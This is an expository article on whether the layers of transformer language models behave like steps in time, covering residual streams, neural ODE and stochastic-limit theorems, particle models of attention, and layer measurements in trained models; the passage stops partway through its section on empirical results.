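# Whether depth in transformers behaves like time, and what breaks if it does not

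## What does it mean to treat the layers of a transformer as moments in time?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. To do this, it passes the text through a stack of layers in a fixed order. The layers share one design but have different weights. Small models have about six layers, and large ones have about a hundred.

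Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of these models, often describe layers as moments in time. They write that a model "first" works out the grammar of a sentence and "then" its meaning, or that it "has decided" on an answer by layer 20. Some papers make the comparison explicit. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) describes a growing line of work that "treats depth as discrete time", and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) calls the layer number "layer time". Part of the comparison is correct. The rest consists of empirical claims about trained models, which could be false without affecting the correct part.

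### One token's way through the stack

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, the list has 4,096 entries. The model then keeps one running vector for each position in the text, and each layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

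Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It computes three smaller vectors at every position, called the query, the key and the value. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (Bethencourt de León and Holm, 2026) informally describes the query as the information a position needs, the key as the descriptor that queries are matched against, and the value as the content. Multiplying the query at one position with the key at another gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The second part, a small feed-forward network or MLP, then processes each position separately.

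Most current models also normalise the vector before each part, an arrangement called pre-norm. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, slightly renumbered, layer $\ell$ does the following:

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{Attention}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

$$m_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell))$$

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

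Here $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The sum $a_\ell + m_\ell$ is the layer's update. Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size, so attention and the MLP respond to the direction of the residual stream and hardly at all to its length. After the last layer, number $L$, the model normalises once more, multiplies by an output matrix and applies softmax to get the probabilities:

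$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W_{\mathrm{out}})$$

The plus signs deserve attention. A layer never replaces the vector it receives, so the final state is the embedding plus all the updates:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

Whatever layer 2 adds to the residual stream is still there at layer 22 unless some layer in between adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe the stream as a communication channel between all layers. Ignoring normalisation, one can multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later layer to see how much the later layer picks up of the earlier layer's output. They call these products "virtual weights".

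Perplexity is one of two measures of the output that recur in experiments on layers. It is the exponential of the average loss, where the loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten candidates, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

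The other measure, KL divergence, compares two whole distributions, for instance a model's predictions before and after a researcher has removed a layer:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Suppose the intact model gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the altered model gives them 50% each. With the intact model as $p$, the divergence is about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so the measure is not symmetric. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. KL divergence also works when a model gives too few correct answers for a count of them to be useful. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) found that their own 781-million-parameter model answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly, so they measured the shift in the whole distribution instead.

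The equations above describe the standard transformer, and some leading models have already left them behind. *DeepSeek-V4*, the technical report on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out a design that widens the residual stream into several parallel streams. In the notation of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the update becomes

$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

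where $A_\ell$ merges the streams into one input, $C_\ell$ spreads the output back over them, and $B_\ell$ mixes the streams with one another. The Kimi Team, at the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, goes further in *Attention Residuals* (2026): each layer takes a weighted selection from the outputs of all earlier layers, with weights that depend on the input. Peng and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. Depth may also do different work in these designs. *DepthBench* (2026), a comparison of ten architectures, found that the benefit of giving more capacity to depth varied strongly with the architecture. What researchers have learned about layers in the standard transformer therefore needs a fresh test in the newer ones.

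### Two axes, both of which people call time

A three-layer model that has received three tokens holds twelve vectors, counting the embeddings. The grid shows which vectors feed directly into which.

| | Position 1: "The" | Position 2: "cat" | Position 3: "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 3 | A3, from A2 | B3, from A2, B2 | C3, from A2, B2, C2 |
| After layer 2 | A2, from A1 | B2, from A1, B1 | C2, from A1, B1, C1 |
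| After layer 1 | A1, from A0 | B1, from A0, B0 | C1, from A0, B0, C0 |
| Embedding | A0 | B0 | C0 |

Going up a column means going through the layers at one position, and going right means moving through the text. *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* (Zhang, 2026) treats these as the two ordered axes of every transformer. It notes that attention mixes vectors along the text with weights that depend on their content, while the standard model just adds vectors along the layers.

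Text generation happens on the horizontal axis. C3 yields the probabilities for the fourth token. Once the sampling procedure has picked that token, say "down", the model starts a fourth column at the bottom and runs through all its layers again. Farid, who counts training as a third clock beside layers and generation, says that one tick of the generation clock contains a full run of the layer clock.

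"Time" can refer to either sequence position or depth, sometimes within a single literature. Csordás and colleagues call positions "timesteps". In a passage on "The Duality of Time and Depth", the Kimi Team uses "time" for the sequence and compares depth with it. Readers of a transformer paper therefore have to check whether "earlier" means an earlier position or an earlier layer.

The two orders can also disagree. A3 sits higher in the stack than C1, but C1 belongs to a later word. Once the words are fixed, neither vector is used to compute the other. When a model processes a prompt, the hardware normally computes a whole row together, so C1 exists before A3. When the model writes the same three words itself, it finishes the column over "The" before it has chosen "sat", so A3 exists before C1. The top of one column can affect the bottom of the next only through the chosen token.

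Most statements like "by layer 20 the model has..." concern a single column, usually the last one. But C2 alone does not determine C3, because attention also draws on A2 and B2. So if the layers form a dynamical system at all, meaning a state that changes by a rule, its state is the whole row. Farid accordingly describes the tokens as particles that act on one another as they move through the layers.

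### Five claims in one comparison

"Depth is time" bundles at least five claims:

1. Layers execute in order.
2. Each layer depends on the output of the one before it.
3. States at different layers share one coordinate system, so that a given direction means the same thing at layer 5 and at layer 25.
4. Steps are small, and the rule that produces them changes slowly from layer to layer.
5. The same layer number marks the same stage of processing for every input and every model.

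The architecture fixes the execution order. Layer 12 takes $h_{11}$ as input, so it cannot run until layer 11 has computed it. Everything else on the list depends on the weights learned in training.

In a formal sense, each layer depends on the layers that run before it. But $h_{11}$ is the sum of the embedding and eleven updates, and layer 12 may respond strongly to what layers 2 and 5 added and hardly at all to what layer 11 added. Layer 12 substantively depends on layer 11 only to the extent that its update would change if layer 11 had added nothing.

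The tool for this is the Jacobian, the matrix that says how a small change in a layer's input changes its output. For one position in Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and each entry gives the response of one output number to one input number. Write $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the functions that compute the updates of the first two layers, and $J$ for the Jacobian of $f_2$ at $h_0$. Then, to a first approximation,

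$$h_2 \approx h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0) + J f_1(h_0)$$

The first three terms would be the same if both layers had received $h_0$ and run in parallel. Only the last term depends on layer 2 running after layer 1. A large last term means that layer 2 builds on layer 1's output. If the term is close to zero, running the layers in parallel would give nearly the same result.

Fernando and Guitchounts, who include the unchanged part of the stream in their Jacobians, compared the 64 directions in which one layer's output varies most with the 64 to which the next layer is most sensitive. The overlap was at or near chance in three models. This is evidence against close coordination between neighbouring layers, but it does not rule out dependence, since a layer can use weaker directions or something added ten layers earlier.

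All the layers of a transformer write into one vector space, because each layer adds to the vector it received. No layer can rotate its axes on its own without spoiling the sum. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. They say the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that no single entry of the vector needs to mean anything. The architecture does not guarantee that a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer, so a later layer could treat as grammar what an earlier one had used for something else.

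There is some evidence of continuity across layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at two points per layer on 1,000 text samples and correlated each entry with itself at the next point. Most entries showed strong correlations, above 0.8 on average even in the earliest layers. The architecture accounts for some of this correlation, because each later vector is the earlier one plus an update. High correlation between neighbours is also weak evidence that layers as far apart as 5 and 25 are similar, because small changes accumulate. The logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state, depends on similarity between distant layers.

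The claim that layers take small steps sounds the most like physics. A differential equation gives the rate at which a state changes. Euler's method, the simplest way to solve one numerically, is to take the current rate, move along it for a short interval and repeat. The layer equation has the same form, with an interval of one. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) infers from this that researchers can analyse the activations as a continuous trajectory. The form alone doesn't support that conclusion, because any function $g$ whose output has the same size as its input can be written as $g(h) = h + (g(h) - h)$, even if it moves the state a long way. The comparison is informative only if the updates are small and neighbouring layers apply similar rules, neither of which is guaranteed. As Farid notes, each block has its own weights and the number of steps is small and fixed. A recurrent network applies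 the same weights at every time step, and Fernando and Guitchounts concede in their earlier paper that transformers lack the inherent dynamics in time that such networks have.

Whether a step counts as small also depends on what it is measured against. The earlier paper found that the absolute length of the steps in Llama 3.1 8B rose towards the end, most steeply in the last third. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues divided the length of each update by the length of the stream it was added to, and found a sharp drop around the middle of the network, with a rise only in the last few layers. The two results are compatible because the stream grows longer through the layers, and an update of a given length changes the direction of a longer vector less. One paper could therefore report acceleration, and the other smaller contributions from late layers, even though the models behaved in much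 the same way.

The last claim, common stages, is the easiest to assume without saying so. Researchers find that some piece of information becomes readable at layer 15 on one kind of prompt, and people start to cite that number as a property of the model. But a simple continuation and a hard arithmetic problem may reach comparable points at quite different layers. Layer numbers also don't mean the same thing across models, because layer 20 is the end of a 20-layer model but only a quarter of the way through an 80-layer one. For this reason, researchers often use relative depth, $\ell/L$. This puts models on the same scale but assumes that a deeper model stretches the same process over more layers rather than adding new stages at the end.

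The sentence "the model has settled on its answer by layer 20" assumes more than execution order, which is all the architecture guarantees and which means only that layer 21 has not run yet. Reading an answer off the state at layer 20 requires shared coordinates or a trained translation between layers. Generalizing about layer 20 beyond the prompts tested requires common stages. "Settled" also implies that later layers will leave the answer unchanged, which none of the five claims establishes.

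### Three pictures of what the layers do

Which of these claims we should expect to hold depends on what the layers are for. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing theories of what layers do into three groups, and each group relates depth to time differently.

The oldest idea is staged composition, which Liu and colleagues call "compositional assembly". Each layer, or group of layers, works with results from earlier ones. In the textbook version, early layers handle syntax, middle layers meaning, and late layers complex reasoning. For example, to answer a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, some layer has to supply "France" before another can look up "euro". As Csordás and colleagues point out, a transformer has no loop that would let an earlier layer receive the first result,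 so the second lookup must happen in a later layer.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, compares the whole network to a straight-line program in which each layer sets some components of the stream and later layers can read all the components set so far. The comparison shows that staged composition requires later layers to depend on earlier ones, but not necessarily on their immediate neighbours. For example, layer 20 may use a result from layer 3 and nothing from the layers in between. The steps also don't have to be small or follow similar rules, and a good stage may well change the state abruptly.

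In the smooth-path picture, which Liu and colleagues call "procedural assembly", the layers are small steps along one continuous curve, like the steps of a numerical solver. A deeper model follows the same curve in finer steps, and relative depth serves as time. This picture treats depth as time most literally and needs most of the listed conditions: shared coordinates, small steps, a slowly changing rule, and the same relative depth for the same stage across models. Each small step barely alters the next, so neighbouring layers are almost independent. Over thirty steps, though, the small influences add up, and the late layers act on a state that the early ones have moved far from where it started.

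In the averaging picture, which the paper calls "ensemble averaging", each layer still makes a small update, but the layer numbers don't mark stages of a process. Many layers attempt roughly the same correction, each with its own error, and adding them cancels part of the errors, much as the mean of many rough measurements is better than any one of them. If each of $L$ layers contributes $1/L$ of the correction and the errors are independent, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, so four times as many layers halve it. A layer doesn't need the previous layer's result, and depending on it would do harm, because errors that move together do not cancel. The layers must still share coordinates, at least for the quantity being corrected, so that their corrections can be added.

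| Claim | Staged composition | Smooth path | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers execute in order | True by construction | True by construction | True by construction |
| Each layer depends on the last | Needs dependence on some earlier layer, not always the last | Weak from step to step, strong over many steps | Does not need it |
| Shared coordinates | Needs only that later layers can find earlier results | Needs them throughout | Needs them for the correction |
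| Small steps, slowly changing rule | Needs neither | Needs both | Small steps; similar aims, independent errors |
| Same layer, same stage | In its strict form, the same early stages at the same layer number across models | Across models, at the same relative depth | No stages to mark |

The pictures lead to different, testable predictions. Under strict staged composition, Liu and colleagues argue, simple inputs should stop changing early while harder ones continue to change. A 12-layer and a 48-layer model should also resemble each other at the same layer numbers near the bottom, with the deeper model adding new stages on top. Under the other two pictures, a smooth path and averaging, individual updates should be smaller in deeper models. Consecutive updates point in much the same direction on a smooth path, whereas under averaging the direction of one update does little to predict the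 direction of the next.

A real model can mix the three. After measuring how states change from layer to layer, Liu and colleagues favour averaging for most of the middle layers, but they treat the first and last layers separately and allow for a weaker form of composition. Layers may also fall into groups, each with its own function and made up of layers that largely repeat one another. Depth would then behave like time only from one group to the next. Swapping layers 14 and 15 could be harmless if they belong to the same group, but swapping that whole group with the next would wreck the computation.

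## When does a stack of layers become a differential equation?

The smooth-path picture compares layers to the steps of a numerical solver. Mathematicians have worked out when this comparison holds, mostly for residual networks (ResNets), the image-recognition models that made it common for a layer to add its output to its input. Transformers use the same addition, so much of the theory carries over. In its simplest form, the theory requires that the steps shrink as the network gets deeper and that neighbouring layers have similar weights.

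### One layer as one Euler step

Let $\theta_\ell$ stand for the weights of layer $\ell$ and $f$ for the function that computes its update. Now put a factor of $1/L$ in front of every update, where $L$ is the number of layers:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \frac{1}{L}\, f(h_{\ell-1}, \theta_\ell)$$

Let time $t$ run from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, so that each layer takes up $1/L$ of it. Rearranging gives

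$$\frac{h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}}{1/L} = f(h_{\ell-1}, \theta_\ell)$$

The left side is the change in the state divided by the time the change took. If $L$ grows and the weights approach a smooth function $\theta(t)$, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = f(h(t), \theta(t))$$

Each layer is then one Euler step of length $1/L$ along the solution.

Take a state that is a single number, starting at $x = 1$ and following the rule $dx/dt = -x$. The exact value at time 1 is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.368. A four-layer network with this rule removes a quarter of the state in each layer, so the state goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.563, 0.422 and finally 0.316. Deeper networks come closer:

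| Layers | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.316 | 0.051 |
| 8 | 0.344 | 0.024 |
| 16 | 0.356 | 0.012 |

Doubling the depth roughly halves the error. Euler's method holds the rate at its starting value throughout each step, which introduces an error proportional to $1/L^2$. Over $L$ steps, the total error is proportional to $1/L$.

Without the factor there is no such convergence, because each added layer lengthens the process instead of dividing it into smaller steps. Under the same rule, the first layer would remove the whole state and leave 0. Under the rule $dx/dt = x$, the outputs of networks with the factor approach $e$, about 2.718, as the networks get deeper. Networks without it double the state in every layer, which gives 16 after four layers and 65,536 after sixteen.

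Chen, Rubanova, Bettencourt and Duvenaud popularised the continuous view in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018). In their models, called neural ODEs, a network computes the hidden state's rate of change and a solver integrates it from input to output. Whether a standard ResNet approximates such a model is a separate question.

### Neighbouring layers have to be similar

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) took up this question in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* They started from a ResNet with the $1/L$ factor, drew a continuous rule through its layers, and bounded the distance between the network's states and the solution of the resulting equation:

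$$\left\| h_\ell - h(\ell/L) \right\| \le \frac{e^K - 1}{2K} \cdot \frac{C}{L}$$

Here $K$ limits how strongly the update responds to a change in the state, and $C$ is the largest acceleration the continuous rule can produce. The state accelerates when it moves to a place where the rule gives a different rate, or when the rule itself changes with depth. If neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount however deep the network is, the rule must change by that amount within a time of $1/L$. Then $C$ grows in proportion to $L$, and the bound stops shrinking as the network gets deeper.

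One of their counterexamples has a single weight per layer, alternating between $+1$ and $-1$. Each layer adds its squared weight divided by $L$, which is always $1/L$, so a network that starts at 0 ends at 1. A continuous version that moves the weight gradually between $+1$ and $-1$ passes through weights near zero, where the update almost vanishes, so it ends at $1/3$. The gap of $2/3$ is the same at every depth, even though the weights are bounded and the steps shrink as depth grows.

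The example also shows that a finite network does not determine a single differential equation. If one interpolates the updates instead of the weights, the rate is always 1 and the continuous version ends at exactly 1. Some curve always passes through 32 states, so calling a network a differential equation is more informative when the claim covers a family of networks whose states approach one common curve as depth increases.

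Solutions of this kind of differential equation also never meet if they start at different points, a restriction that layers need not obey. If the state is a single number, the inputs must therefore keep their order. A layer that adds $f(h) = -2h$ to its input, with no small factor, reverses that order in one step by sending 1 to $-1$ and $-1$ to 1. Sander and colleagues trained 300-layer ResNets on two target functions, one the negative of the other. The paths were smooth and separate for one target, but jagged and crossing for the other. The restriction is much looser in a space of thousands of dimensions because paths can go around each other. Two paths that cross in a flat plot may also be far apart in the full space.

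### Independent random weights give a stochastic equation

Developers normally draw each layer's initial weights at random, independently of the other layers. Neighbouring layers' weights are then unrelated, and $1/L$ is the wrong scaling factor. Independent updates behave like a random walk, in which $L$ steps of a fixed length cover a distance proportional to $\sqrt{L}$ rather than $L$. If each step has length $1/L$, a hundred steps end only about $1/10$ from the start, and this distance goes to zero as $L$ grows. Steps of length $1/\sqrt{L}$ cover a distance of about 1 at any depth.

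*Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (Marion, Fermanian and colleagues, 2022) proves theorems about the factor that scales each layer's update in an untrained network of depth $L$. With independent weights, $1/\sqrt{L}$ is the only power of the depth that gives a useful network in the limit, while with weights that trace a smooth function of depth, the critical factor is $1/L$.

| Factor on each update | Independent random weights | Weights smooth in depth |
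|---|---|---|
| Larger than $1/\sqrt{L}$ | State explodes | State explodes |
| $1/\sqrt{L}$ | Stochastic differential equation | State explodes |
| Between $1/\sqrt{L}$ and $1/L$ | Output equals input | State explodes |
| $1/L$ | Output equals input | Ordinary differential equation |
| Smaller than $1/L$ | Output equals input | Output equals input |

Most entries in the table are theorems about unlimited depth. Marion and colleagues proved that the explosions in the last column occur in linear networks, and showed them in simulations for other networks.

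A stochastic differential equation adds random shocks to the motion. In their simplest case it consists of nothing else:

$$dH_t = \sqrt{2/d}\; dB_t\, \sigma(H_t)$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the state, $\sigma$ is the network's activation function, and $B_t$ is a matrix of independent Brownian motions, the continuous version of a random walk. All the randomness comes from the initial draw of the weights, after which the network is deterministic. The state's path through the layers is continuous in the limit but has no velocity, because it jitters at every scale. Knowing which way the state moved in one layer doesn't help predict which way it moves in the next. The network also approaches its limit more slowly than in the smooth case. The error bound falls as $1/\sqrt{L}$, so halving it takes four times as many layers rather than twice as many.

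A network's weights can also fall between random and smooth. Marion and colleagues generated weights of adjustable roughness for 1,000-layer networks and found that the critical factor moved gradually from $1/\sqrt{L}$ to $1/L$ as the weights became smoother.

### What training preserves

All of this describes networks that have learned nothing yet. Training changes every weight, and could create smoothness or destroy it.

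Sander and colleagues proved that training preserves smoothness across depth in the simple case of purely linear layers, provided that the initial loss is small, the weights are bounded, and neighbouring layers start within a constant times $1/L$ of each other. The difference between neighbours stays of order $1/L$ throughout training, and the weights converge to a smooth function of depth. This happens because similar neighbours receive nearly the same state and error signal, so training pushes them in nearly the same direction.

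A year later, Marion, Wu and colleagues extended the result to nonlinear networks in *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks towards Neural ODEs* (2023). They assume the $1/L$ factor, starting weights that are smooth in depth (for example, identical in all layers), a smooth activation function, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For any finite training time, the trained network then approaches a neural ODE as its depth grows. Under some further assumptions, including that the layers are wide enough for the amount of data, the result also holds for unlimited training time.

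They then trained convolutional ResNets with the $1/L$ factor on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One of the activation functions they compared was ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and has a sharp corner at zero. GELU is a rounded version of ReLU.

| Activation | Starting weights | Test accuracy | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Same in all layers | 79.9% | Yes |
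| GELU | Independent | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in all layers | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 88.4% | No |

Training kept the smoothness in the first row, as the theorem predicts, but didn't produce it from independent weights. The smooth network was also the least accurate of the four, though identical starting layers may hurt a network for reasons other than smoothness. Marion and colleagues judged smoothness by eye, from plots of randomly chosen weights, but their result gives no reason to expect training to produce a smooth path on its own.

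The small factor by itself doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Sander and colleagues added it to a standard 101-layer ResNet and got the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 (95.5%) and almost the same on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs (77.9% with the factor, 77.8% without).

Later work has relaxed the smoothness condition so that only the average behaviour of nearby layers has to vary smoothly. For example, if odd layers add $3/L$ to a number and even layers subtract $1/L$, neighbouring layers never become alike. But each pair adds $2/L$, so the state zigzags more and more tightly around a straight line from 0 to 1 as $L$ grows. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) builds on this idea with a "Neural Mean ODE", in which the model has a probability distribution of weights at each depth instead of a single set, and the state follows the average update. The paper also includes a version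 of the analysis for transformers.

Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved that ResNets with two-layer MLP blocks converge to a limit of this type during training. After a bounded number of training steps, the error is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{L} + \sqrt{\frac{D}{LM}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}$$

where $D$ is the number of entries in the state and $M$ the number of hidden units per layer. The middle term depends on the product $LM$, so many narrow layers can average as well as a few wide ones. Chaintron and colleagues write that the analysis applies "formally" to transformers in which the size of the query and key vectors stays bounded. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026) recasts the limit of such networks as a gradient descent process that is easier to analyse.

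Most of these proofs assume plain gradient descent, but large language models are usually trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient for each weight. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) covers that case, and again requires the distribution of weights to change continuously from layer to layer. According to the paper, simply extending an earlier proof for ResNets would give error bounds that grow triply exponentially with the number of training steps. Even if correct, such bounds can be too loose to be useful for a real training run.

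### Tokens as interacting particles

Lu and colleagues (2019) described the row of vectors in a transformer as a system of particles that interact through attention. If $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$, its motion is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j a_{ij}(t)\, V(t)\, x_j + g(x_i, t)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that particle $i$ gives to particle $j$, the matrix $V$ computes the values, and $g$ is the MLP. Real layers apply attention first and then the MLP. Lu and colleagues recognised this as a known numerical method that splits a force into two parts and applies them in turn. For a model without normalisation, Bethencourt de León and Holm show that the split changes the result of a step of length $\Delta t$ only by an amount proportional to $\Delta t^2$. An ordinary transformer block has $\Delta t = 1$, so this result gives no reason to expect the difference to be small.

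Geshkovski and colleagues (2023) proved that, in particle models where every layer has the same weights, tokens gather into clusters as depth goes to infinity. The result depends on that assumption, which suits models that reuse their layers better than ordinary ones. Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural ODE Transformers*, simulated 40 tokens in three dimensions with attention alone. Clusters formed when the weights were constant, but not when the weights grew with depth as the team had seen in a trained model.

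Random weights also change the outcome. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) analyses untrained transformers without MLPs, with a $1/\sqrt{L}$ factor and independent random value matrices. As depth grows, the tokens follow a stochastic equation on a sphere, with the same noise driving every token. Two tokens can then end up at the same point or at opposite points, whereas in models with fixed weights all tokens typically merge.

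Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models*, included the MLPs. They gave attention a factor proportional to $1/L$ and the same weights in every layer, and gave the MLPs a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$ and independent random weights. In the limit, attention becomes a steady drift and the MLPs become noise. For a fixed number of tokens, the mean squared error is at most a constant times

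$$\frac{\log L}{L} + \frac{1}{m}$$

where $m$ is the width of the MLPs. One transformer can thus combine both kinds of limit, with one sublayer acting like a smooth force and the other like random shocks. The theorem covers the model at the start of training, however, and training can give the MLP updates a common direction that independent random weights lack.

The result closest to current language models comes from Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*. Their model has normalisation before each sublayer, attention restricted to earlier positions, and attention and MLP in sequence. They write $\varepsilon$ for the length of one step and treat the weights as a schedule, a function of depth that stays constant within each layer. If the schedules of ever deeper models approach one limiting schedule $\theta$,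 the states approach one common flow:

$$\text{largest error} \le C_T\left(\varepsilon + \int_0^T \|\theta^\varepsilon(t) - \theta(t)\|\, dt\right)$$

Here $\theta^\varepsilon$ is the schedule of the model with steps of length $\varepsilon$, $T$ is the total time, and $C_T$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. A deeper model lowers the first term in the brackets, but it lowers the second only if its weights also come closer to $\theta$. Bounded weights don't guarantee that they will.

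Without a limiting schedule, the same calculation shows only that each model stays close to its own differential equation, whose rule jumps at every layer boundary and changes whenever the number of layers does. A 40-layer and an 80-layer model could each track such an equation without passing through similar states at the same relative depth. The models may still converge through averaging, as the zigzag example shows, but establishing this requires an argument about averages, because small steps alone do not ensure that models of different depths follow similar paths.

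### A language model built to satisfy the conditions

Tong and colleagues designed their model, DiffEqFormer, so that its weights vary smoothly with depth. A small auxiliary network takes a depth $t$ and generates all the attention and MLP weights for that depth. Since $t$ can take any value, the designer can choose any number of steps. Attention and the MLP receive the same input and their outputs are added, so each layer is a plain Euler step.

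The team compared the model with ordinary transformers of the same depth and vector size on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Its perplexity was slightly lower in every case:

| Design | Ordinary transformer | DiffEqFormer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-small | 22.60 | 22.06 |
| GPT-medium | 17.85 | 17.67 |
| GPT-large | 15.64 | 15.43 |
| Llama-1B | 10.17 | 9.68 |

On most other language tasks, the models did about equally well. A transformer can therefore have smooth weights and still predict text well, whereas models with smooth weights lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the weights have to change with depth. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a small model that shared its weights between layers had a perplexity of 36.27, against 22.84 for DiffEqFormer.

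Tong and colleagues also trained models with 18 steps, then fine-tuned them on a different dataset with 9, 12, 18 or 24 steps. With a light form of fine-tuning, the versions with 12, 18 and 24 steps beat a GPT model that had used 24 layers throughout. This flexibility is consistent with a continuous model, but it doesn't prove that the versions follow a common path, because fine-tuning let each one adapt to its new step length. Smooth weights don't guarantee small steps either, since a smooth function can change a lot between adjacent sample points when there are only 18 of them.

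### What ordinary transformers lack

Ordinary transformers have neither the explicit $1/L$ factor nor weights that start out smooth in depth. The GELU activation in GPT-style models is smooth enough for the theorem on training, but their layers start with independent weights, which violates its assumptions. Tong and colleagues also found that certain properties of the attention weights change smoothly with depth in DiffEqFormer but show no clear pattern in ordinary transformers.

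The missing factor directly affects the length of the residual stream. In the random networks of Marion and colleagues, which have no normalisation, the expected squared length grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 per layer if the updates are not scaled down. Over 32 layers, the typical length grows at least 650-fold. Multiplying the updates by $1/\sqrt{32}$ keeps this growth below 1.7-fold.

Pre-norm transformers avoid such an explosion because normalisation keeps the updates from growing with the stream. Suppose that every update has the same length as the embedding and that they all point in unrelated directions. The stream's length then grows with the square root of the number of layers, and the update of layer $\ell$ is $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ times as long as the stream it joins. This ratio is 50% at layer 4, 25% at layer 16 and 12.5% at layer 64.

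So steps can shrink relative to the stream without any explicit factor, but how much they shrink depends on the layer's number, not on the total depth. In this example, layer 4 makes a 50% change in both an 8-layer model and a 100-layer model. Adding layers extends the end of the path and leaves the early steps as coarse as before, whereas in the smooth-path picture every step must become finer.

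A small factor can also be implicit in the weights. Multiplying an update by $1/\sqrt{L}$ has essentially the same effect as drawing its output weights from a narrower distribution, and training can shrink updates further. Marion and colleagues cite several findings of this kind, with different values for the factor. De and Smith (2020) found that batch normalisation, a technique common in ResNets, acts like a factor of $1/\sqrt{L}$. Cohen and colleagues (2021) put the factor in trained ResNets at about $1/L^{0.7}$. Bachlechner and colleagues (2021) let networks learn the factor for each layer, and in transformers it ended up near $1/L$.

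Even a network with the right factor may be too shallow for the limit to describe it well. Sander and colleagues' bound limits the error of a 32-layer network to $0.03\,C$ if $K$ is 1, but only to $34\,C$ if $K$ is 10, which is too loose to be useful in practice. To save memory during training, they also tried running layers backwards to recover earlier states, which works only if the steps are small enough. The method failed when they applied it to 23 layers of a standard 101-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, but it worked in much deeper networks.

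Writing a layer as $h + f(h)$ therefore doesn't make a transformer a differential equation. A trained model could still behave like one without an explicit $1/L$ in the formula, but finding out requires measuring it.

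## Do trained language models move along a smooth path?

If trained models followed a smooth path, deeper models would take smaller steps, and consecutive steps would point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues measured both in open language models. They found that deeper models do take smaller steps, but the direction of one step poorly predicts the direction of the next.

### How far each layer turns the residual stream

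Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the residual stream before and after each layer. Because of normalisation, this angle captures most of the change that matters to later layers. Their main test model was Pythia-410m, a 24-layer model from a family of open models built for research. They ran it on 4,800 web documents containing about 2 million tokens.

The first and last layers turn the stream by nearly 90 degrees, and most layers in between turn it by roughly 26 degrees each. To count the exceptions, the team clustered tokens by their 24 angles. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all made turns of similar size, but for the other 0.4%, the stream nearly stopped turning partway through.

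Strict staged composition predicts that easy tokens will stop changing early. But the early-stopping tokens that the team checked were the first tokens of their documents, so they stood out by position rather than difficulty. The expectation itself is also open to question, because a layer with nothing to add to the next-token prediction may still write information that later positions will use, which would keep the residual stream changing direction.

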